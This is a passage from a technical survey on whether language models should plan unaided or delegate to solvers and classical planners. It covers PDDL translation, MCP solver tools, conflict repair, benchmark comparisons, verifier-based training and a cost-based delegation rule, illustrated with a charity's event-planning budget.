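Those models are now old, but the gap between planning and translating also appears in newer ones. In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave Blocksworld problems with up to 100 blocks to Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen2.5-Coder. When the models planned directly, none solved more than 20 percent of the problems with 30 blocks. When they wrote PDDL instead, Gemini made no mistakes even at 100 blocks. The planner ran out of time on the large problems, so the researchers counted an answer as correct if the PDDL matched a reference file. Gemini's score therefore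 doesn't show that a planner could solve all those problems.

They also noticed that benchmark descriptions tend to match the PDDL almost line by line, which makes translation easier than it would be in practice. A warehouse manager might describe 10,000 carts in one sentence, but the PDDL for that sentence could run to thousands of lines. They instead have the model write a short program that generates the PDDL. With this method, the strongest models made no errors on such problems. In the larger problems of two domains, direct translation used between 1.5 and nearly 4 times as many reasoning tokens as the new method.

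### Building the problem with a live solver

When a model writes a formal problem in one go, a single wrong symbol can make the whole text unusable. The model can instead build the problem in pieces, with a program checking each piece as the model writes it.

*MCP-Solver* (Szeider, 2025) sets this up with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic for connecting models to other programs. The server gives a model access to MiniZinc, Z3 and SAT solvers. Szeider (2026), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, describes six tools for working in MiniZinc. Three add, replace or delete one item, such as a variable or a constraint. The others show the current problem, clear it or run the solver. The system became more reliable when Szeider removed some of the tools in an earlier version.

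For the charity, the model would add the variables, the two constraints and the objective one at a time. If it wrote a constraint about an undeclared event F, the server would reject that line and report the position of the error. If it gave B a cost of 30 pounds instead of 300, the server would accept the line, because it is valid MiniZinc. When the trustees asked for 135 attendees, the model would add one constraint to the existing problem and run the solver again.

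Szeider demonstrates the system by finding the shortest tour of Austria's nine provincial capitals. The model writes the constraints, the solver returns a 1,564-kilometre route flagged as optimal, and the model lists the cities in order.

The success rates in Szeider's tutorial come from a related system, CP-Agent, in which the model writes and runs Python code for a constraint solver and gets the output back after each run. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, CP-Agent solved all 101 problems in the CP-Bench benchmark, taking about 52 seconds for each. The best fixed sequence of prompts solved about 70 percent. In one puzzle the numbers were too large for the solver, so the agent rewrote the sum digit by digit with carries. On a sample of ten problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 87 percent of the time, and DeepSeek v3.2 and Grok succeeded 80 to 83 percent of the time.

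Before this test, Szeider clarified 31 ambiguous problem descriptions and corrected 19 of the benchmark's reference models. The perfect score therefore applies to clearly worded problems, and real requests are often closer to the ambiguous originals.

*Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models* (Saraiva and Kirste, ICAPS 2026) presents a similar design for classical planning. It uses Unified Planning, a Python library that stores a planning problem and can send it to several planners. The model reads the domain, creates an empty problem, and then declares objects, starting conditions and goals through tool calls. The library rejects any declaration that doesn't fit the domain, such as a goal that names two blocks for a property that applies to only one. When the model first asks for a solution, the tool returns an instruction to compare the problem with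 the original request. The planner runs only if the model's next call asks for a solution again.

They tested two open-weight models on 2,550 problems from Blocksworld, Logistics and Rovers, a domain about planetary exploration vehicles.

| Model | Wrong formalizations, PDDL as text | Wrong formalizations, tool calls | Problems without a valid plan, tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 7.06% | 0.24% | 2 of 2,550 |
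| GPT-OSS 120B | 5.53% | 0.59% | 12 of 2,550 |

The tool calls clearly helped, but building the problem in small pieces may not have been the reason. Qwen made an average of 24.5 modelling calls per problem, while GPT-OSS made only 3.2 and often declared the entire problem in one call. Runs that did this still got 99.5 percent of the formalizations right. The self-check corrected a wrong formalization in only 2.7 percent of runs.

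Saraiva and Kirste give most of the credit to the library's checks, which rejected 1,612 of nearly 93,000 tool calls. The text version had no such checks, so the comparison can't separate their effect from that of the more structured format. The requests also came from templates, and Saraiva and Kirste say the method still needs testing on ambiguous and incomplete ones.

### Writing the planner in advance

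A model that formalizes every request repeats much of its work when the requests are similar. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026), in *Planning in the LLM Era*, argue that the model should instead write a planner once for a whole family of problems. People can then test the planner, maintain it and run it without calling the model again.

In Thought of Search, for example, the model writes two functions. A successor function lists the states that one step can reach from a given state, and a goal test checks whether the plan is finished. An ordinary search algorithm then uses these functions to find a plan. AutoToS automates the debugging by testing the code and reporting errors to the model.

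For the charity, a state would be the set of events chosen so far. The successor function would add any unused event that still fits the budget and the hours, and the goal test would compare the attendance with the target. Starting from an empty set, the search can reach 19 combinations. It finds B+C+D when the target is 130, but none of the 19 reaches a target of 135, which proves that request is infeasible.

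In methods such as Tree of Thoughts, the model itself performs these two functions, so every step of the search requires a call to it. A model takes as long to write a sentence as code takes to examine thousands of states, so the search has to skip most possibilities and is no longer guaranteed to find a plan.

Katz and colleagues describe two other kinds of program that a model could write in advance. One is a full PDDL model, including the domain file that an expert had to write for LLM+P. The other is policy code, which produces an answer without searching. The attendees-per-pound method, which missed the charity's best plan, is a simple example of policy code.

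Their position paper argues from earlier work and reports no new success rates. Szeider's tutorial gives figures for a narrower use of the same idea. Given a MiniZinc problem and about 15 small examples, a model spends ten minutes proposing extra constraints that might speed up the search, and a solver times each one. In a problem about scheduling golf groups, one such constraint cut the solving time from more than ten hours to three minutes. These constraints can rule out valid solutions, so the original problem runs alongside in case the constrained version fails.

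The money this design saves depends on the number of requests. At LLMFP's price of ten cents per request, a charity that plans once a month would spend $1.20 a year, too little to justify much work on a reusable planner. A delivery firm with 10,000 requests a day would spend $1,000 a day. The stronger argument for a small organization is that someone can test the program before relying on it, whereas each new translation could introduce a new error.

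The design works less well when requests keep changing. If the trustees decide that two events can't be on the same weekend, someone has to add dates to the program. It also works less well when important facts emerge only during the task. Katz and colleagues give the example of an assistant that has to send payments to all of a user's friends. The number of friends isn't known until the assistant looks them up, and it may not be clear whether a payment is possible until the assistant tries it. Katz and colleagues think policy code is the most promising option for such tasks, since it can mix looking things up with acting.

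### Asking the user what to change

"Unsatisfiable" is a correct answer to the trustees, but it doesn't tell them what to do. Many solvers can also return an unsatisfiable core, a set of constraints that can't all hold together. For the charity, the smallest core contains the budget and the attendance target but not the volunteer hours. Even with unlimited volunteers, the charity could attract at most 130 people with 1,000 pounds.

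The model can then use the solver to find how far each limit would have to move. With attendance at 135 and hours at 10, the lowest possible cost is 1,050 pounds. With the original budget and hours, the highest possible attendance is 130. The model can give the trustees two options, finding another 50 pounds or accepting 130 attendees, and add that more volunteers wouldn't help. Someone working by hand might well have asked for more volunteers, because C+D+E uses all ten hours.

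Hao and colleagues built a loop like this into their travel planner. For a trip from St. Petersburg to Rockford, the core shows that the flight is the problem. The model confirms that no flight exists, looks up other destinations and suggests one. If the user agrees, the model edits the code and runs the solver again. If the user disagrees, they can give a reason, and the model makes another suggestion.

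They tested the loop with GPT-4 on 39 impossible requests for Christmas trips. One simulated user accepted every suggestion, and five others each refused to change one thing, such as the budget or the destination. Within ten rounds, the system reached a feasible trip in 78.6 percent of cases, compared with 63.7 percent when the model didn't see the core. Users who wouldn't change their budget were the hardest to help, with a success rate of 59 percent. Each round with them cost about 65 cents.

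Without a solver, the model succeeded only 25.2 percent of the time. That comparison exaggerates the solver's contribution, because the model without it had to make all its suggestions at once, without feedback on whether they worked. The test also counted any feasible trip as a success, even if a real traveller might have preferred not to go.

An infeasible request can contain more than one conflict. If the trustees wanted 145 attendees, the core might again contain only the budget and the target. Raising the budget to 1,050 pounds would make A+B+E affordable, but that plan takes 12 hours, so the solver would report a second conflict. The trustees would then have to choose between 1,050 pounds with 12 hours and 1,100 pounds with 11.

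Vieira da Silva, König and Gehlhoff (2026), in *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning*, found the same thing in a small production system, where one request needed two rounds of repair. Their system uses GPT-4o to explain conflicts and propose changes, which it makes only after the user approves. It gave fully satisfactory explanations in three of four infeasible cases. In five other initially infeasible cases, repeated repairs always produced a working plan.

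The explanation that fell short involved a request to move a part to another station and drill it. In two of five runs, the system proposed making the destination the same as the starting point. That removed the conflict, but the plan no longer included the move. Cutting the charity's attendance target to zero would also make its request feasible, so the trustees need to see each proposed change before the model runs the solver again.

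## The view that the strongest models can plan unaided

Critics, translations and repair loops take work to build, and researchers designed most of them for models that planned badly. If models learn to plan well, they may no longer need to delegate. Planning unaided also avoids the mistakes that can occur when a model translates a request into a formal language or when someone writes a critic.

Much of the evidence for this view comes from researchers who used to doubt it. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* that language models "fail to plan reliably" and that even reasoning models could not compete with planners. By November 2025 they had tested GPT-5 and changed their minds, and in 2026 they added results for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

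### A test on 360 new tasks

Corrêa and colleagues generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, to reduce the risk that a model had seen the answers in training. The tasks were far larger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks instead of five. Each prompt contained the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. The models had no tools and one attempt per task, and a task counted as solved only if VAL accepted the plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task.

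Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks. The best planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, and LAMA, the planner that earlier studies usually chose for comparison, solved 204. GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none.

The researchers then replaced every name with a random string, which makes no difference to a planner. The table shows the number of tasks solved in each domain, out of 45.

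| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, scrambled | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
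| Total | 234 | 205 | 152 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini's overall lead depends on the choice of domains. It comes from Childsnack, which involves making sandwiches for children with allergies, and Spanner, in which a worker collects spanners along a one-way path to tighten nuts at the end. On the other six domains combined, Scorpion Maidu leads Gemini by 181 tasks to 156. Plans in Childsnack and Spanner repeat the same few actions. In Spanner, it is enough to pick up every spanner, whereas a general planner may waste time on plans in which the worker leaves spanners behind and can't go back for them.

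Gemini trails furthest in Rovers, Miconic and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. It solved about half as many Rovers tasks as Scorpion Maidu, and it missed nine of the 45 Miconic tasks, while each of the study's three planners solved them all. Plan length may be part of the reason, since LAMA's longest plans in these three domains ran from 860 to 1,438 steps. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini leads in Blocksworld, where plans get about as long, and GPT-5 found a valid Miconic plan with 1,729 steps.

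With the names scrambled, GPT-5 solved 53 fewer tasks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognized Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone, so it may have drawn on its training there. But it lost seven tasks in those four domains and seven in the other four, which it never recognized, so recognition doesn't seem to explain its scores. Like o1's results, these are evidence against the claim that models merely retrieve plans.

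### What the scores leave out

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan and did not test optimal, temporal or numeric planning. Numeric planning matters most for the charity, because its limits on money and hours apply to totals. A model that can plan how to stack 400 blocks may still fail to keep a running total under 1,000 pounds.

The models also received a complete formal description of every task, whereas the trustees would send an email, which a model could misread before it started to plan. The scoring gave no credit for recognizing that a task has no solution, and the request for 135 attendees has none.

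The main qualification is that VAL discarded the invalid plans. When a classical planner fails, it usually runs out of time or memory and returns nothing, but a model may return an invalid plan that looks fine. Both count as unsolved in the table, but only the model's failure could mislead a user. The study is therefore much better evidence for doing without a solver than for doing without a verifier.

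Even a small error rate adds up. If a model gave the charity an invalid plan 2 percent of the time, and the errors were independent, a treasurer who planned once a month would have about a 22 percent chance of getting at least one invalid plan in a year.

### The cost of doing without a planner

The classical planners in the study each ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically solved a task within seconds. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, has 671 billion parameters and needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that models use orders of magnitude more energy and time than planners, and consider this difference decisive for practical use.

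But their comparison starts from a finished PDDL file. When a request arrives in ordinary language, all of these designs need a model to read it, so unaided planning adds only the cost of the extra reasoning, which matters mainly to organizations with many requests.

On some large tasks, a language model is faster than a planner. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) reports a test of GPT-5.2 on 48 tasks in Blocksworld and 48 in Grippers, a domain in which robots carry objects between rooms. The model solved all 96, taking about 102 seconds each. With a limit of 300 seconds, the planner Fast Downward solved 13 tasks in Blocksworld and 7 in Grippers, while another planner, OPTIC, solved 22 and 31. However, the researchers chose the tasks to strain the planners, and both domains have simple recipes that always produce a valid plan.

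### Newer models

Other results for newer models are less consistent. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on 600 of PlanBench's renamed Blocksworld problems. Claude 4.6 solved 60.5 percent and GPT-5.2 only 6.2 percent. Corrêa and colleagues found that the older GPT-5 could solve many much larger scrambled tasks, so GPT-5.2's low score may reflect how much reasoning the test set-up allowed. Users who read that a model can plan should therefore check the test settings as well as the model's name.

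In the most recent tests, the models instead act step by step in simulated environments. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed 80.3 percent of 157 planning tasks. On the spatial puzzles in *MindTopo* (2026), it solved 82 percent of the easy planning episodes but only 18 percent of the hard ones. These scores aren't comparable with those on PDDL tasks, but they suggest that the strongest models still fail as problems get harder.

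### Shortest plans

Corrêa and colleagues think classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be the shortest one. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, challenge this with results for Gemini 3 Pro. Their Blocksworld tasks require the model to dig certain target blocks out of towers and stack them. In the main version, each tower holds at most one target, and a formula gives the length of the shortest plan:

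$$C = \sum_{b} 2\,\mathrm{depth}(b) + 2(k-1)$$

Here $k$ is the number of targets and $\mathrm{depth}(b)$ is the number of blocks on top of target $b$. Moving a covering block to the table takes two actions, and so does placing each target after the first. With seven blocks on one target and three on another, the shortest plan has $2 \times 10 + 2 = 22$ actions.

Gemini found shortest plans for some tasks with more than 100 targets. Beyond about 25 targets, LAMA either failed or found increasingly wasteful plans, and an optimal planner ran out of time. But the planners had only 60 seconds per task, and the paper's description of Gemini's precision as near-perfect seems inconsistent with one of its own figures. In the series with growing numbers of targets, Gemini solved about 58 percent of the tasks but found a shortest plan for only 21 percent. When each tower held two targets, the share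 solved with a shortest plan fell to 10 percent, and the valid plans were typically 25 to 35 percent longer than necessary.

Gemini used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest plan, regardless of the task's size. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that it works through the towers one after another, and its written reasoning supports this. The bookkeeping is impressive, but the task involves little search because each tower can be cleared separately. The charity can't decide on its events one at a time, because they draw on the same limited money and hours.

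The researchers who had found that models rival planners returned to delegation when they needed to guarantee the shortest plan. In *LeanPlan* (October 2026), Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write a heuristic function for each domain that estimates how many steps remain, and prove that the estimate is never too high. The proof checker Lean verified the proof, and an ordinary search program then used the heuristic to find the plan.

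For Miconic, the model's heuristic is

$$h = 2W + R + F$$

where $W$ is the number of passengers waiting, $R$ is the number in the lift and $F$ is the number of other floors the lift still has to visit. Each waiting passenger must get in and out, each rider must get out, and one move reaches at most one of the floors. Suppose the lift is at floor 1 and two people at floor 3 want to go to floor 5. The estimate is $4 + 0 + 2 = 6$, which is exactly the length of the shortest plan. Because the estimate is never too high, the search can use it to skip branches without missing a shorter plan.

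LeanPlan solved 281 of 900 competition tasks, compared with 221 for Scorpion, a leading optimal planner. In three domains that had not been public before, it solved 67 of 270 tasks and Scorpion solved 51. Its proofs guarantee the plans it returns, but they don't certify that a task has no solution.

### Moving the verifier into training

If an unaided model is only occasionally wrong, a developer could use a verifier to train it and perhaps do without the verifier afterwards. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (Verma, La and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such method, PDDL-Instruct.

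Training has two phases. In the first, the model learns from correct and incorrect plans, with explanations of why each action works or fails. In the second, it writes its own plans as a chain of states and actions, and VAL checks every step. A reasoning loss compares each state the model wrote with the state that the action really produces:

$$d(s, s') = |s \setminus s'| + |s' \setminus s|$$

The distance counts the facts that appear in one state but not the other. If the model picks up a block but fails to delete "the hand is empty", the distance is 1. The loss adds a small penalty when VAL reports an unmet precondition, a wrong effect or a missed goal. A second loss then penalizes invalid complete plans and wrong predictions of whether a plan is valid. The cycle repeats up to 15 times, and the model gets no feedback at test time.

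The table shows the percentage of 100 test tasks per domain that Llama-3-8B solved.

| Domain | Before training | After phase 1 only | After both phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 78 | 94 |
| Blocksworld, renamed | 1 | 32 | 64 |
| Logistics | 11 | 23 | 79 |

Detailed feedback outperformed a bare "valid" or "invalid" by 15 percentage points on the renamed problems and by 5 and 7 on the other two domains. Training took only 30 hours on two graphics cards. Verma and colleagues report similar gains for GPT-4, though it is unclear how they applied these losses to a model whose weights are not public.

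They describe the test domains as unseen, but their sample training prompts are Blocksworld problems. The 94 percent figure is therefore probably for new problems in a familiar domain. Such a model would suit a charity that always plans the same kind of event, but the result doesn't show the model has learned to plan in general.

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, tested that directly in January 2026. They first trained Qwen-3-1.7B, a very small model, to imitate a planner's solutions in ten domains. For one version they stopped after a single pass through the data and continued with rewards from VAL:

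| VAL's result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Valid plan that reaches the goal | +1.0 |
| Plan that runs but misses the goal | +0.1 |
| Syntax error or other failure | 0 |
| Action with an unmet precondition | −0.1 |

The model writes three plans for each problem, and training makes the plans that score above the group's average more likely. If the three score 1.0, 0.1 and −0.1, the average is about 0.33, so only the first becomes more likely. The model never sees a correct answer in this phase, and any plan that works earns the full reward. If all three plans fail in the same way, the model learns nothing from the comparison, so it needs some ordinary training first.

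| Training | New problems in the ten familiar domains | Problems in two unseen domains |
|---|---|---|
| Three passes of imitation | 82.9% | 0% |
| One pass of imitation, one with rewards | 78.1% | 0% |

With the rewards, the model reached roughly the same level in fewer passes, but each pass took about five times as long. The effect also differed greatly between domains, which the averages don't show. The rewards raised the share of Satellite problems solved from 16 to 34 percent but lowered the share of Parking problems solved from 56 to 14 percent.

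On the 500 problems from unseen domains, neither version produced a valid plan. Most of their actions were legal under the new domains' rules, but the plans looped or wandered without reaching the goal.

That result may not carry over to larger models. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well in scrambled domains that it showed no sign of recognizing, so some form of training evidently produces skills that transfer. Belcamino and colleagues suggest that ten domains may be too few. *Self-CriTeach*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a method that might provide more, in which a model writes new planning domains that supply both practice problems and rewards.

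Even in familiar domains, a success rate of around 80 percent is too low for a plan that nobody checks. Verma and colleagues suggest using their trained models inside the LLM-Modulo loop, where better first drafts should reduce the number of verification rounds.

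## The view that delegation should be decided request by request

A model that plans correctly 80 percent of the time needs a solver only for the remaining 20 percent of requests. This suggests a fourth position, that a model should decide whether to delegate each request based on how likely an error is and how much work it would take to avoid one.

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, break the decision into three questions: whether the model can answer well enough alone, whether the tool would improve the answer, and whether the improvement is worth the cost. In one test, models described subjects from real chat logs, with and without web search. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without searching and 0.86 when it had to search every time. Picking the better of the two answers for each request gave 0.94, with searches on only 39 percent of requests. In one test of GPT-OSS-120B,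 searching improved 44 percent of the answers that needed help but worsened 32 percent of those that were already good.

The 0.94 score is an upper limit, because nobody knows in advance which answer will be better. GPT-5.5's answers also vary from run to run, so picking the better of two would raise the score even if searching made no difference. A solver is less erratic than a web search, but its answer can still be misleading if the model gives it the wrong problem.

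### The delegation rule

Let $u$ be the chance that an unaided plan is wrong and $d$ the chance that the result is wrong after delegation. Let $L$ be the loss from a wrong plan and $c$ the extra cost of delegating. Planning unaided then costs $uL$ on average, and delegating costs $dL + c$. Delegation is worthwhile when $uL > dL + c$, or

$$u > d + \frac{c}{L}$$

Suppose $d$ is 0.03 and delegating costs the charity 1 pound, mostly in the treasurer's time. If a wrong plan would lose the charity a 200-pound deposit on a hall, the threshold is $0.03 + 1/200 = 0.035$. If the plan is a rough draft and a mistake would waste 5 pounds' worth of somebody's time, the threshold is $0.03 + 1/5 = 0.23$.

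For a model that is wrong one time in ten, the cheaper option depends on the request. With the deposit at stake, planning unaided loses an average of £20, while delegating costs £7. For the rough draft, planning unaided costs £0.50 and delegating costs £1.15.

The rule also shows when it is worth knowing which requests are risky. Suppose half of the charity's requests are easy ($u = 0.04$) and half are hard ($u = 0.30$). The table shows the average cost per request in pounds.

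| Policy | $L$ = 200 pounds | $L$ = 5 pounds |
|---|---|---|
| Never delegate | 34.00 | 0.85 |
| Always delegate | 7.00 | 1.15 |
| Delegate only the hard requests | 7.50 | 0.68 |

When a mistake costs 200 pounds, even the easy requests are above the threshold for delegating, so the charity can delegate everything without separating easy requests from hard ones. When a mistake costs 5 pounds, separating them saves about a fifth compared with never delegating. Separating them also becomes useful when the solver is expensive. If delegating cost 20 pounds, the threshold for the 200-pound loss would rise to 0.13, which lies between the easy requests and the hard ones.

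Always delegating when mistakes are expensive is a good policy only if the model is rarely more reliable alone than with the solver. If the model were wrong on only 1 percent of the easy requests, for example, it would be more reliable alone on those requests. With 200 pounds at stake, an easy request would then cost 2 pounds on average unaided and 7 pounds delegated, and higher stakes would widen the gap.

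### Estimating the two error rates

$d$ covers the whole route, including the model's translation of the request and its report of the answer, so using an exact solver does not make it zero. In the tests described earlier, Qwen 3.5 failed to get a valid plan on 2 of 2,550 templated problems when it built the problems through tool calls. GPT-4o with LLMFP failed on 13.6 percent of allocation requests. With $d$ at 0.136, the charity's threshold for the 200-pound loss would be 0.141 instead of 0.035.

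*From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) surveys how models can act on their own uncertainty. It finds that most methods help a model decide whether to call a tool but not what to do about errors in the tool's output, so in effect they treat $d$ as zero.

The other error rate, $u$, depends on both the model and the request. On the 360 planning tasks that Corrêa and colleagues generated, $u$ was 0.94 for GPT-4.1, 0.43 for GPT-5 and 0.32 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The charity could infer little from these figures about its own requests, which are smaller and involve sums.

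The charity could instead give the model some past requests and check the plans with a verifier. Showing that $u$ is below a low threshold takes many plans. If $u$ were exactly 0.035, the chance of $n$ correct plans in a row would be $0.965^n$, which first drops below 5 percent at $n = 85$. The treasurer would need 85 correct plans in a row to be reasonably confident that the model can plan without a solver when the deposit is at stake. For the rough draft, 12 would be enough. A small charity may never have 85 comparable requests, which is another reason to delegate when mistakes are expensive.

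These estimates also go out of date. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) studies systems that pass some cases to an expert whose reliability changes, and shows that the best rule uses the expert's current reliability. In planning, both error rates can change whenever a developer updates the model, so the charity would have to repeat its test.

### Chow's rule and learning to defer

The rule is a version of an older result about machines that classify things, such as handwritten digits. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when such a machine should decline to answer. Suppose an error costs 1 and declining costs $c$, and let $\eta_z(x)$ be the probability that $z$ is the right label for input $x$. In the form given by *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the machine should decline when

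$$\max_z \eta_z(x) \le 1 - c$$

and otherwise give the most likely label. The best guess is wrong with probability $1 - \max_z \eta_z(x)$, so the machine declines when its chance of error is at least $c$. This is the delegation rule with $L = 1$ and $d = 0$, apart from ties, where both choices cost the same.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability often doesn't matter. With two labels and $c = 0.2$, the machine should answer if one label has a probability above 0.8, whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Likewise, the treasurer only needs to know whether $u$ is above or below the threshold.

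Chow's rule has no place for a helper who makes mistakes. Research on learning to defer adds one, such as a doctor who takes over some of a classifier's cases. The standard result comes from Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. If $M$ is the expert's answer and $Y$ the right one, the system should defer when

$$\Pr(M = Y \mid X = x) \ge \max_y \eta_y(x)$$

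A classifier should defer to an expert when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best guess. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (2023) describes this as a generalization of Chow's rule. A fixed penalty of 0.2 for declining to predict leads to the same decisions as an expert who is right 80 percent of the time.

Mozannar and Sontag's result leaves out the cost of asking. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, include it for a pair of classifiers, where the second is more expensive to run. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are their answers, the best rule is to use the second when

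$$\Pr(Y = h_2(x) \mid x) - \Pr(Y = h_1(x) \mid x) > c$$

The left side equals $u - d$, so this is the delegation rule when $c$ is measured in units of one error. Jitkrittum and colleagues also show that the loss from a wrong decision grows with the case's distance from the threshold. If the charity's threshold is 0.23 and a request has $u = 0.25$, planning it unaided wastes only $0.02 \times 5$ pounds, or 10 pence.

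Many systems decide whether to delegate using only the first model's confidence. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that this works as well as the best rule if ranking cases by confidence gives the same order as ranking them by $u - d$, for example when $d$ is the same for every case. It can fail when the second model is a specialist, as a solver is. A model may be equally unsure about a tight budget and about which guests will get along, but a solver helps only with the budget. Low confidence is also a poor reason to delegate when a request is too vague for either route to get right, because delegating then only adds to the cost.

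When several solvers are available, *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) shows that the system should compare its own answer with the most reliable expert for that case. If the solvers differ in cost, the charity should instead choose the one with the lowest $dL + c$. Suppose a quick method has $d = 0.08$ and costs 10 pence, while a thorough one has $d = 0.03$ and costs 1 pound. The quick method is better for the rough draft, where its total is 50 pence against 1.15 pounds. The thorough method is better for the deposit, where its total is 7 pounds against 16.10.

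### Routes fixed by a designer

The simplest way to apply the delegation rule is for a designer to decide in advance which types of request go to a solver.

In *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*, Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen (2026) built such a system on a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer. Arithmetic, algebra and logic questions go to exact solvers, and word problems go to Phi-4-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. To identify a question's type, the router reduces the question to a pattern of word classes, such as "command, number, operator, number", and compares it with patterns learned from 40 labelled examples.

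On 100 new questions, the router always picked the right route, and the system answered 98.3 percent correctly. When Phi-4-mini had the same solvers but chose among them by calling tools, it answered only 58.7 percent correctly. On logic questions it often didn't call the solver, and on algebra it wrote malformed calls.

That comparison favors the router, because its model could write up to 512 tokens on word problems. With a limit of 30 tokens, the system scored 78.0 percent. The difference is clearer on the solver questions. The router got all of them right, while the tool-calling version got 95 percent right in arithmetic, 76 percent in algebra and 59 percent in logic. A larger model would probably make fewer malformed calls.

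Delegation can even save time on such a small device. The arithmetic solver took a millisecond, whereas the model took about six seconds and was right less than half the time. But a good estimate of $u$ isn't enough. In an earlier version of the system, Sadhu and colleagues added a component that accurately flagged doubtful answers, but overall accuracy stayed at 70.7 percent because the system had no better way to answer the flagged questions.

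The router scored perfectly largely because the test questions were easy to tell apart. They came from datasets with very different wording, and hand-written rules also sorted them perfectly. The charity's email states its limits in ordinary sentences, so this router would probably classify it as a word problem and send it to the model.

A designer can also divide the work within each request. Sze and Zhang, in *Engineering an Agentic Scheduler* (2026), describe a system they built at Microsoft and deployed on Azure. In their example, a martial arts club's teams share a training facility. One team needs four hours of Muay Thai sparring, split into two sessions at least two days apart, without clashing with the other teams' bookings.

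Before scheduling starts, the application turns the source data and the user's requirements into explicit constraints. The model interprets looser wishes, such as keeping Friday light, and proposes session times. Ordinary code checks the hours, spacing and conflicts, and a person reviews the schedule. This fits the delegation rule well. Comparing a few dates takes almost no computation, so it makes sense to check every schedule rather than guess which ones are wrong.

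*Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) compares several ways of dividing the work in school scheduling. At one extreme, the model writes all the code for the optimization problem. At the other, it has tools for the changes school officials are likely to want, such as relaxing a constraint for one school or shifting the balance between goals. Ready-made tools leave fewer ways to misstate the problem, but they can't handle a request the designer didn't foresee.

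A deployed scheduler can still work poorly. In Office 365 for IT Pros' *The Sadly Unfulfilled Promise of the Outlook Calendar Agent* (2026), a user who works with people from California to Ukraine describes hoping to hand over the rescheduling of meetings to the agent, which Microsoft introduced in April 2026. The agent struggled to schedule meetings. One user's experience is limited evidence of how often it fails, or of whether better checks would have helped.

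### Classifiers that choose a solver

When requests vary too much for fixed rules, a separate step can classify each one and choose a solver. In *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition*, Xu, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had language models do this for a mixture of logic problems, constraint puzzles and questions about which patients fit a clinical trial. The model chose one of four solvers and translated the problem for it. The table shows percentages, and the last column gives the best result from several ways of prompting the model without a solver.

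| Model | Right solver chosen | Correct with solver | Correct without solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.0 | 92.1 | 75.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 99.3 | 73.4 | 67.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 92.9 | 26.2 | 56.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 97.7 | 12.6 | 60.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.8 | 8.0 | 48.7 |

Choosing a solver was easier than writing in its language. Qwen-2.5-7B chose almost as well as GPT-4o, but it usually couldn't write the solver's language. Its $d$ was 0.87 and its $u$ was 0.39, so delegation would have been a mistake at any stakes. Training the three small models on 5,000 examples helped a lot, but only Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B then did better with a solver (59.6 percent) than without one.

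The right decision also varied with the type of problem. On constraint puzzles, GPT-4o scored 95.6 percent with a solver and at most 74.4 percent without one, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did better without one. On first-order logic problems, GPT-4o did better without a solver, scoring 76.0 percent compared with 69.1 percent with one. These models are old, so the figures are more useful for showing how much $u$ and $d$ can vary than as current estimates.

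*SymbolLKG* (Fan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar router using Llama 3.3 on 500 problems. The router chose the intended solver 86 percent of the time, and always did so on the two sets of constraint problems. In most of its errors, it chose a different solver that could also handle the problem, so these errors did little harm.

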